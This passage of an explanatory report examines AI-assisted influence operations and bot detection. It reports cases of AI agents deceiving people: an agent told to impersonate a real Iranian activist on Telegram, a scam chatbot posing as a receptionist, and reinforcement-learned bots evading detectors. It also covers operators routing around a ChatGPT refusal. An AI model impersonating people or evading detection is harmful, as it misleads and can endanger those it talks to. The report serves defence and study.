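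The closest case is an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran. Its operators copied a real activist's Telegram account and had an AI agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn how he wrote. They told the agent that it was now this man and used it for live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. An impostor who records the political views of people living under Iran's government could endanger them, even if the conversations persuade nobody.

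This agent used a real man's reputation, so it didn't have to earn anyone's trust as Carol would. It's also unclear how autonomous it was. It could keep producing material without a person directing each session, but at least four people who worked for the group's media outlets took part, and a committee approved content. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the Telegram messages before the agent sent them.

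It was the only one of Anthropic's nine influence cases in September 2026 with live conversations of this kind. OpenAI's February report describes none in the four influence operations it covers. The Chinese operators claimed to have provoked a dissident into arguing on X, but they had hundreds of staff, and a person may have typed the insults. Models have come close to running whole campaigns in Anthropic's simulations, but the exposed cases include no confirmed example of a political bot that conversed with strangers for weeks without supervision. Such bots might exist undetected, especially if they run on downloaded models.

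The clearest examples of automated conversation in these reports come from fraud. OpenAI's February report describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where automated messages and human operators continued the deception. Once he trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write messages pressing him for money. The criminals' records suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

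## Whether influence operations have grown

Exposed campaigns show how operators use bots, but not whether there is more of this activity than before language models. Growth can mean more operators, fake accounts or messages, or more real people reached or persuaded, and these don't have to rise together. If the construction firm replaces its comment writers with a model, it may post five times as many comments from the same forty accounts to the same few thousand residents. If a rival firm then starts a campaign against the bypass, the number of operators doubles, but the two campaigns' effects on residents' opinions may cancel out.

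| Measure | In the bypass campaign | Where evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Messages produced | Comments posted in a month | Archives of a propaganda site, counts of posts on a platform |
| Accounts run | Carol and the other thirty-nine | Platforms' suspensions, software that classifies accounts |
| Operators active | One firm | AI companies' reports on customers they have banned |
| Real people reached or changed | Residents who read a comment, and those who change their minds | Views and replies, a story's share of online discussion, surveys |

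The Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign offers a rough baseline for one operator. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that it had a staff of 400, produced nearly 1,000 items a week at its height, ran 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. The item count probably leaves out much of the staff's work, since it comes to only two or three items per employee per week, while the agency reportedly expected some staff to write dozens of comments a day. The reach estimate doesn't measure persuasion, and Eady and colleagues found no meaningful change of opinion among the Twitter users they surveyed. No comparable yearly series exists for the period since, so researchers have to study each kind of growth separately.

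### A propaganda site that switched to a language model

The most direct evidence on the number of messages comes from DCWeekly.org, a website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. By then, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had collected a nearly complete record of what the site had published. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

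Until that September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and swapped in their own site's name. Around 20 September (the paper also gives the 23rd), they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers dated the switch by two signs: the text stopped matching its sources, and one of the first rewritten articles carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes left in the articles described the slant the operators wanted, such as favouring Republicans, and some scored the source article's importance.

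After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues excluded the two months before the switch, when output had fallen sharply, because including them would have exaggerated the increase.

It is less obvious why a language model would raise output here, since copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. The scores suggest that the operators also used the model to choose articles, which may have been the slower job. They had more to choose from as well, because the model could translate Russian reports and add the desired slant to mainstream ones.

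Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treated 28 such groups as topics, and estimated what share of each article belonged to each topic. From those shares they calculated the article's entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the first topic's share of the article, p₂ is the second's, and so on. An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as the text spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the paper calls it almost a doubling.

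This average is also a questionable measure of a site's range. The researchers calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the results, so it shows that a typical article mixed more topics. A site with 28 articles, each on a single, different subject, would score 0. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that coverage broadened. A different classifier scored articles from June and October between 0 and 1. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Hamas's attack on Israel that October could have affected these scores, but both rose even after the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

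The rewritten articles were about as convincing as the copied ones. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods raised readers' agreement with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be chance. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with only ten articles from each period, an unlucky selection could hide a modest difference.

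A before-and-after study like this can show that output jumped when the method changed, and the known date makes a slow, unrelated trend an unlikely explanation. But Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time. The operators might have been reorganising during the two quiet months, and a new manager or a larger budget could also have raised output. The study also covers only one site, so it is a poor guide to how much other operators gained.

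More articles also did not necessarily bring more influence. The site published more than a dozen invented stories, and most of its articles probably served to make it look like a real newspaper when it did so. The study covers articles on a news site, which never has to answer its readers, so it is not evidence that a bot like Carol could keep up an argument with a neighbour.

### Fewer posts from Russian and Chinese accounts

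On X, the number of messages from influence campaigns seems to have fallen. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracked accounts that covertly promoted Russia or China in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and found that they had cut their post volume by half. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. Original posts didn't get longer either.

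The posts did change in other ways. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for pro-Russian accounts and doubled for pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts went silent for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. Two Six Technologies infers from the posts that operators are probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it, but it can't see which tools they use.

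To be included, an account had to share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, have no declared link to either government, and either post automatically or pretend to be somebody else. Analysts and machine-learning models identified these accounts with an average precision of 86% (about 14 of every 100 accounts flagged didn't belong) and an average recall of 83% (they missed about 17 of every 100 that did).

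Recall is the less reliable of these two figures, because analysts can only calculate it from accounts they already recognise as fake. This is a particular problem here because the study's main finding is that fake accounts behave more like people. If the busiest operators have moved to accounts that the models wrongly classify as human, the measured number of posts could fall while the true number rises. The study also covers only X, so it would miss any operators who have moved to other platforms.

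The study also leaves out "burner" accounts, which spread a single story, and "deep cover" accounts, which discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. The second exclusion removes many of the accounts most relevant here, and would rule out a foreign-run persona that only ever argued about a bypass.

Two Six Technologies also reports that operators aren't widely using AI agents to open new accounts, and instead reuse old ones for new campaigns. The New York Times investigation mentioned earlier found that groups in China, Iran and Israel used AI agents to open accounts in some campaigns. Both findings can be true if the practice is still rare.

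The company sells this kind of analysis and offers its full report only on request, so outsiders can't easily check the classification. However, it would probably gain more from reporting an alarming result than a fall in posts, and its findings on reach are not alarming either. A typical account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, some of them from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10% for the whole group. Most of the network was therefore repeating a few accounts, and a model that writes new text would be of little help with that.

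The two studies are compatible because the same technology can help one operator publish more and another attract less suspicion. DCWeekly needed a steady supply of articles to pass as a newspaper in 2023, while an X account that posted all day in 2026 risked suspension.

### Why counts of exposed operations mislead

The number of active operators is harder to estimate, because most figures count only the ones someone has caught. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total includes scams, hacking and other abuse. Only two of the case studies in the October report are labeled as influence operations or influence activity, and one of these concerns Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI had caught before.

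A cumulative total also can't fall. A year earlier, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) counted more than 20 operations and networks since the start of 2024. The company therefore reported about 20 in roughly the first nine months and about 20 more in the following year. Judging by these round numbers, the pace didn't increase. Even an increase might have been due to more investigators or more ChatGPT users.

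OpenAI's total also misses operations that use only other companies' models. The company described itself in February 2025 as "one AI company among many", and a year later it noted that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Adding several companies' totals doesn't give an accurate count either, because it can count the same operator twice. For example, the influence-for-hire business that Anthropic banned in 2025 was linked to an operator that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name A2Z. Operators who use only downloaded models appear in neither company's total.

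Careful operators are also less likely to appear in the data. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that look the same whether or not the user is honest. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. Operators who learn to avoid detection may drop out of the statistics without becoming less active.

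Changes in disclosure can look like changes in the number of influence operations. OpenAI's earlier reports covered many kinds of abuse together, but in June and August 2026 it published separate accounts of Chinese and Russian activity, so a count of publications would suggest a burst of influence operations that year. In the other direction, Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign campaigns. As a result, the public may hear about fewer operations even if the number hasn't fallen.

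Platforms' figures for fake accounts need similar care. In August 2026, during a debate about American data centres, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted against data centres, according to Moon (2026), in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. A Clemson researcher found that most of the bots blamed for the public backlash had no engagement, as Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*. Twitter had already suspended a Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts in 2019, before language models could have run it, according to Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*.

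Many accounts that publish AI-written text are not part of covert campaigns. X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026, and The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) describes the removal as a crackdown on spam and fake engagement. Someone who uses a model to reply to popular posts and gain followers may have no political aim.

The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) argues that states and other groups are using AI to expand their information operations. It cites two figures to show that the internet is increasingly artificial. Bots generate more than half of internet traffic, according to the security company Imperva, and more than half of a sample of 65,000 English-language web pages from 2020 to 2025 were AI-generated, according to the marketing firm Graphite. Neither figure measures influence operations. Bot traffic includes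 the programs that search engines use to index pages, and a company can use AI to write articles about its own products. The Soufan Center attributes part of the increase to people who want clicks and money.

Graphika examined nine established influence operations and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI, often with poor results, according to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). This is good evidence of wide adoption, but a study of nine existing operations can't show that new ones have appeared. In *400 and Counting*, Maitland and Lee (2025) used their company NewsGuard's database of false claims about the war in Ukraine. They found that Russian influence operations overtook official state media as the largest source of these claims in 2025. The operations may have produced more claims, or state media may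 have produced fewer, and the database contains only claims that NewsGuard found and debunked.

### The elections of 2026

Investigators found a lot of foreign activity around the US midterm elections in November 2026. AI-made advertisements from candidates or their supporters are a separate matter, because an open political advertisement isn't presented as the spontaneous opinion of strangers.

One well-documented Russian case involved very few bots. Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, a new X account posted two fake videos accusing a Democratic Senate candidate of misconduct. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that 15 accounts immediately shared the post, and that Darren Linvill of Clemson identified them as bots. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts reshared their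 posts in replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea. By the evening after the videos appeared, X had suspended the original account and one of the three with large followings.

In this case, the bots gave the post its first shares, and the large accounts brought it an audience. But the view count may not be reliable. A Bloomberg investigation, quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), found that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the views of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. Without X's data, nobody can tell how many of the 857,000 views came from people.

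X also suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iranian, Chinese and Russian operations, but it didn't give a figure for each country (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). Two Six Technologies had estimated that Russia and China each had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts on X, so X could have found 13,000 even if the operations hadn't grown since 2024.

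The methods were also familiar. The Russian group behind the fake videos, which researchers call Storm-1516, had made similar ones before the 2024 presidential election, and Linvill told NPR that the same methods had appeared in half a dozen European countries in the previous six months. Graphika found accounts from the long-running Chinese network Spamouflage posing as American voters, with tactics that closely resembled those of 2024. In ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Linvill saw "no chance" that the network would sway any real political conversation and considered it more effective at harassing and silencing members of the Chinese diaspora.

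Foreign operators were already using ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, and US officials feared they would do the same for the midterms. It wasn't clear in mid-October that they were doing so, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026).

In the Senate candidate's case, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This is a newer way to reach people, and the operators didn't need to control or pay for the tools. If many voters ask an ordinary chatbot about a rumour, a campaign could reach more people without posting another message or opening another account.

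### Reach, demand and the case for a change in kind

Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren have tried to measure reach without relying on view counts. They describe their new study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They tracked 11 stories that Storm-1516 spread between 2023 and 2025 about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used in posts about Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could compare how often it appeared before and after the operators planted the story. In the following week, the average story accounted for about 8% of all posts on X about Zelenskyy.

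That is a large share for an invented story, but it includes posts that ridicule the yacht story, since they also contain the word "yacht", and posts that fake accounts wrote or shared. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which were probably more successful than average. Linvill argues that such a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs, because it changes what people talk about and may lead politicians to misjudge public opinion. The study shows that an operation can reach people, but it doesn't show whether operations reach more people than they used to. Storm-1516 mainly spread its stories through influencers rather than bots that debate strangers.

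The importance of influencers fits an argument that Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in 2023. They called fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown. They argued that false content was already abundant and that most people saw little of it. A small minority consumed most of it, because they wanted it and knew where to find it. Making more would therefore change little unless demand also grew or producers found better ways to distribute it. They also doubted that better quality or personalisation would make much difference.

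Later evidence supports much of this argument. Most fake accounts in the Two Six study attracted almost nobody, and Linvill says that Russia's influencers tell their audiences what they already want to hear. The 8% figure shows that a planted story can get wide attention, but the operators needed established accounts for that. The argument is weaker for comments, because a resident who reads the local newspaper's post about the bypass sees Carol's reply without looking for it. The sceptics also wrote before the large experiments in which chatbots changed the opinions of paid participants.

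Schroeder and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI swarms to change the nature of influence operations. Counts of posts and accounts are a poor test of this prediction, because a swarm of patient, humanlike accounts might post less than the crude networks it replaced. The decline on X could therefore be an early sign of such a swarm. But if swarms were replacing those networks on a large scale, real users should also be responding more, and Two Six Technologies found little engagement in all three years. It excluded deep-cover accounts, though, so there may be swarms it couldn't have seen.

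The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, takes a position between these two. It finds that evidence of AI systems' ability to produce manipulative content has grown since January 2025, while evidence of their effectiveness in real-world settings "remains limited". This evidence is limited partly because researchers can observe so little. X now gives them less access, at a higher price, than Twitter did during the 2016 campaign, and Linvill and Warren had to rely mostly on counts of posts, which can't show whether the people who saw the yacht story believed it.

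## Detecting and hindering bot campaigns

Bot campaigns rely on companies that run language models, supply phone numbers or process payments, and on the platforms that host the accounts and their conversations. Each of these companies can make a campaign harder to run, but can also mistake honest customers for campaign operators.

### Refusals and bans by model providers

Companies that rent out models can refuse an operator's requests and close the account. Nobody knows what share of operators they catch.

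A model's refusal may do little to stop an influence campaign. ChatGPT declined to help plan a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead. The plan had six parts and included sending politicians complaints from invented foreign residents. According to OpenAI, the user's later status report covered every part except the praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most and hardly changed it. The posts that OpenAI found didn't appear to come from its models, and the teams reportedly ran open-weight models themselves, which no provider can switch off.

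The same case shows how a provider's monitoring can connect a new campaign to older ones. When the user asked ChatGPT to polish the report, they gave OpenAI the campaign's hashtags. Investigators searched for the hashtags and found an X account that had used one of them against Takaichi and had insulted a well-known Chinese dissident ten months earlier. A provider can learn this much only if operators are careless enough to keep using its service.

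Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting campaigns by their conversations and disrupting the accounts and tools behind them. That seems right when operators can run their own models. Bans still inconvenience the many operators who prefer hosted models, but they can also affect people who make similar requests for honest reasons, such as translators, campaign consultants and propaganda researchers.

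### Laws that require bots to identify themselves

The European Union's AI Act now requires some of this openness. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), those who use AI to write about matters of public interest must also disclose that they did, unless a person has substantively reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it.

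A late package of amendments postponed only some of these transparency duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The main delay gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the European Commission has published guidelines and endorsed a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply. Feleppa's *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (2026) notes that fines can reach €15 million.

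If the bypass town were in the EU, the construction firm would probably have to label Carol's comments or have an employee review each one and take responsibility for it. The firm could have the comments reviewed without telling readers, so the exception might cover the human-reviewed drafts that already make a campaign cheaper. Lawyers could argue about whether a 36-second glance counts as a substantive review. Nobody can fine the firm without first identifying it, which is a harder problem. A company with a name and an office, such as ChatPlace, has good reason to comply, while an anonymous network abroad has very little. The rules have applied for only four months, which is too short to judge their effect on covert campaigns.

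A narrower California law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. Clearly disclosing the bot avoids liability. The law counts an account as a bot only if people do almost none of its posting, so Carol might not qualify if an employee approves her comments. Even a fully automated Carol might be legal, because the firm wants to influence a council's decision, not an election.

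Labelling the forty accounts as AI would stop them from passing for forty residents, but it would do less to weaken any one argument. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, Claude was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a person or said it was an AI. Labels would also harm people who use a model because they find writing difficult, if neighbours start to dismiss every labelled comment as propaganda.

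### Phone numbers, country labels and proof of personhood

Some rules on phone numbers are meant to make fake accounts more expensive. The University of Cambridge reported in December 2025 that Britain had passed a law against SIM farms in April but had not yet implemented it. The Cambridge researchers propose tracking the price of verifying accounts with British numbers to see whether the ban works. Russia's ban, mentioned earlier, took only Russian numbers off the market.

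Higher verification prices hurt large networks much more than small ones. At the average prices in the Cambridge index, verifying forty accounts costs about $4 with British numbers and about $197 with Japanese ones. The firm behind Carol could easily pay either. A million accounts would cost $100,000 or $4.9 million, a difference that could put a spammer out of business. But the photo ID rules that help keep Japanese prices high also exclude people without documents and make it harder to own a phone anonymously.

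Platforms can themselves raise the cost of fake accounts by refusing virtual phone numbers, as many already do. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies their origin, while a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. Refusing virtual numbers also shuts out honest people who have no other number.

X has begun to show which country an account comes from. The Cambridge team wants other platforms to do the same but notes that many sellers offer ways around the labels. An accurate label would expose a foreign account that claims to belong to an American voter. It would not expose Carol, whose employer is local, and it could cast suspicion on emigrants and travellers who comment on their home country's politics.

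A personhood check tries to tie each account to a real person. In one version, an organisation checks once that someone exists, perhaps with an identity document or an eye scan, and issues a cryptographic credential. The platform can verify the credential without learning the person's name. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of origin one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious objections. Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Rules that require real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

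They therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the check from time to time, and charging a symbolic subscription fee, but they don't measure how many bots each would stop. A fee of a dollar a month would cost the construction firm $40 and the owner of a million bots $1 million, so, like the price of a SIM card, it burdens large networks more than small ones. A credential also proves only that a person once passed the check, so if a resident lends theirs to the firm, a model can still write every comment.

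### How well people recognise bots

Readers are a weak last defence against bots in a conversation. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions about the same post, one written by real users and the other by a language model. Participants picked the human discussion 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model (56%). Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge.

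The participants who did best mostly relied on style, and about half of them mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. Both models are old, and the researchers gave them only a simple instruction and no personas. The test was also easier than real life, because participants knew one of the two discussions was artificial and could compare them. A resident who reads the bypass thread has nothing to compare it with and no particular reason to be suspicious.

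People also couldn't reliably distinguish news articles by language models from articles by people in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants. This was true even of models with only 7 billion parameters. Participants who said they knew the subject well judged more accurately.

Talking to bots for several days may not help people identify them. In a 2024 experiment reported in the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, people discussed politics on a test network for four days at a time and then misjudged which accounts were bots 58% of the time.

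In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer experiment with 80 bots and 225 recruits, 86 of whom took an active part. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message without setting off an automatic detector. Each day for five days, participants named the accounts they suspected and could earn a bonus for being right. They named 42 of the 80 bots at least once, but also 35 of the 225 human accounts. Their accuracy didn't improve over the five days, probably because nobody told them which reports were correct.

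Accounts reported several times were more likely to be bots than accounts reported once. About 47% of the accounts with one report were bots, compared with 63% of those with two and 86% of those with four, though only seven accounts had exactly four. But nobody reported 38 of the bots, so a platform that checks accounts only after complaints would never have checked them.

Suspicion can also lead people to dismiss what is real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a Reddit forum whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. Their collective verdict was right 72% of the time, but over a year they became more inclined to call real material fake. If the same happens with comments, the parent who worries about lorries outside the school may have to prove that they are a real person before anyone will answer them.

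### How well software recognises machine-written text

Some detectors work very well on long texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays written before the release of ChatGPT, so any that were flagged were false positives. Both detectors labelled very few of these essays as AI-written. The error rate rose when "mixed" labels also counted as errors, and for one detector it rose tenfold when less confident verdicts counted as well.

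Detectors have far less text to work with in a social media comment. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested a detector made for social media on posts about disasters. It flagged 39.0% of the AI-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a post was AI-written. A Llama model used as a judge did worse, flagging 19.2% of human posts but only 13.3% of AI-written ones. A platform that relied on either tool during a flood could hide genuine calls for help.

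Detectors do better when trained on text like the text they must identify. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open-weight models imitate real users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the researchers tuned the models to sound more human, a detector could distinguish their replies from real ones with 70–80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Emotional tone was the most consistent difference. Replies selected for being harder to detect were also less like what the real user had said. The detector was trained on output from the same models, an advantage that a platform doesn't have when it faces an unknown operator.

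Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested detection without that advantage. They had two open-weight models imitate thousands of Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, and trained detectors on the resulting posts. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random AI-written post as more suspicious than a random human-written one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The highest AUC was 0.97 on new posts from the same two models, but only 0.72 on posts by fox8, the cryptocurrency network from 2023.

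The picture changed when they judged accounts instead of posts. Averaging the scores of all of an account's posts raised the AUC to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. Each post gives a weak and noisy hint, and averaging removes much of the noise. If the hints are independent, the gap between bots and people, measured against that noise, grows with the square root of the number of posts:

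gap with n posts = gap with one post × √n

If the scores also follow a bell curve, combining 20 posts should raise the AUC from 0.72 to above 0.99. The measured 0.97 is slightly lower, perhaps because one account's posts resemble each other. A detector may therefore classify twenty of Carol's comments together fairly reliably, even if its result for her remark about the lorries alone is inconclusive.

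These results probably overstate how well the detector works. Fox8 used an early model, and Yang and Menczer found the network because its bots revealed that they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may perform badly on today's bots, and they found that a larger model's text was harder to recognise. They also oppose using the detectors for automatic bans. Even a perfect detector would identify only whether a model wrote the text, so it would flag both Carol and a real nurse who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar.

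### A million accounts and twenty thousand bots

A bot detector that classifies most accounts correctly can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. If 2% of a platform's million accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the human accounts will flag 18,000 bots and 49,000 human accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
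| People | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All accounts | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged accounts are bots (18,000 / 67,000). If the platform suspended all of them, it would silence almost three people for every bot. The detector's error rate among people is small, but there are 49 times as many people as bots, so it still wrongly flags a large number of people. For 95% of the flagged accounts to be bots, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one person in a thousand.

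Test results can hide this problem because researchers often use samples with many bots. La Gatta and colleagues combined human reports with several detectors that they had retrained on data from the experiment. The most precise combination caught 68% of the bots, and 87% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Without the human reports, the detectors caught just as many bots, but 83% of the accounts they flagged were bots. In an earlier comparison, a detector that called every account a bot was right 51% of the time, so about half the accounts in that comparison were bots. If the combined test had the same share of bots, only about 12% of the accounts the method flagged would be bots on a platform where 2% of accounts are bots.

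Adding a second, independent test makes flags much more reliable. Suppose the platform acts only if an account also fails this second test, which has the same error rates as the first. It then catches 16,200 bots and wrongly flags 2,450 people, so 87% of the flagged accounts are bots, but it misses 3,800 bots instead of 2,000. The second test has to measure something different from the first, which is one reason defenders have turned from examining single accounts to examining the connections between them.

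### From single accounts to coordination

A coordination detector looks for accounts that behave more alike than chance would allow. Suppose an ordinary reader comments on one in ten of a local newspaper's posts, choosing them independently of other readers. The chance that this reader comments on all six posts that a given account commented on is one in a million (0.1⁶). If thirty-nine other accounts all do so, the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

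Accounts that comment on the same posts may simply share an interest. If six posts are all about a road bypass, parents at a nearby school may have commented on every one. Detectors therefore need to look for similarities that a shared opinion doesn't explain, such as accounts that repeatedly comment within minutes of one another or that also promoted the same cryptocurrency a month earlier. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend looking at timing, links between accounts and whole conversations instead of single posts.

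The researchers' purchases of fake engagement suggest that platforms could already do more to find and remove fake activity. TikTok removed it from posts the researchers reported, but left similar activity on posts they hadn't. The company could evidently recognise fakes once somebody reported them, but its routine monitoring was weaker.

Coordination is also normal in politics. A parents' group that agrees in a chat to comment on the newspaper's post that evening will produce a burst of similar messages from connected accounts. A second test protects these parents less than the arithmetic above suggests, because an organised group can fail several tests for the same innocent reason. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that malicious coordination is hard to distinguish from genuine grassroots campaigns, which operators may train swarms to imitate. The bots in the simulation by Orlando and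 colleagues wrote much more alike than the ordinary users, but nobody had told them to hide the similarity.

Olejnik suggests that a persona's consistency could be another sign of a bot. A real retired nurse is cheerful on some days and short-tempered on others, and she may write differently about football than about a bypass. A bot that receives the same persona description before every comment may sound equally empathetic about everything. Defenders could measure how much an account's tone and opinions vary between subjects, and look more closely at accounts that hardly vary.

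Detecting bots by their unusual consistency is plausible but untested. Olejnik measured how closely models followed their personas but didn't compare them with real people, so nobody knows how much more consistent than a human a bot would have to be to stand out. Some people are very consistent, especially those who go online to argue about one cause. A bot's life story may also be less consistent than a person's, as when Carol's grandsons disappeared from hers, so a detector would have to assess consistency of tone and of facts separately.

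### Payments and fake reviews

Payments to sellers of fake accounts and engagement leave records. For the StratCom study, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers and could reliably follow four. The other six went through payment companies that pool their customers' money, so the public record doesn't show where each sum went next. An authority with legal powers could ask those companies, which have that information. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore want platforms and investigators to work more closely with financial intelligence units. Tracing has reached sellers so far, but the study gives no example of tracing putting a seller out of business.

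Rules on fake reviews apply to buyers as well as sellers. The American ban that took effect in October 2024 also covers fake followers and views bought to exaggerate the buyer's influence for commercial gain. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The best study of the trade, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, used data from before either ban, so it can't show whether the bans work, but repeating it now would be a good test. Under strict enforcement, honest shops could also lose some genuine reviews if websites delete everything doubtful to avoid a fine. Neither ban covers opinions on public matters, such as a resident's view of a road.

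Fake accounts inflate the user numbers that attract advertisers, so a platform that removes them may lose money. To change this incentive, Schroeder and colleagues also propose that platforms pay nothing for content that swarms have spread, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Advertising markets and app stores could exclude platforms that don't comply. This would give platforms a financial reason to act, but it would also give a lot of power to whoever judges compliance. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

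### Proposals for shared monitoring

No single company can follow a whole campaign. OpenAI had access to the plan against Takaichi but not to the accounts, which were on platforms that didn't have the plan. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents. To protect users' privacy, it would receive only narrowly defined data. National regulators could use its reports in their own cases.

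They also want platforms to scan for coordination continuously, under public audit. The scans would check whether accounts act independently, not whether their claims are true, so no one would have to rule on the truth. Platforms would have to disclose quickly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour and give its owner a way to object. In the base-rate example, 49,000 real people could object, so the platform would need either a much better detector or a very large staff to handle appeals.

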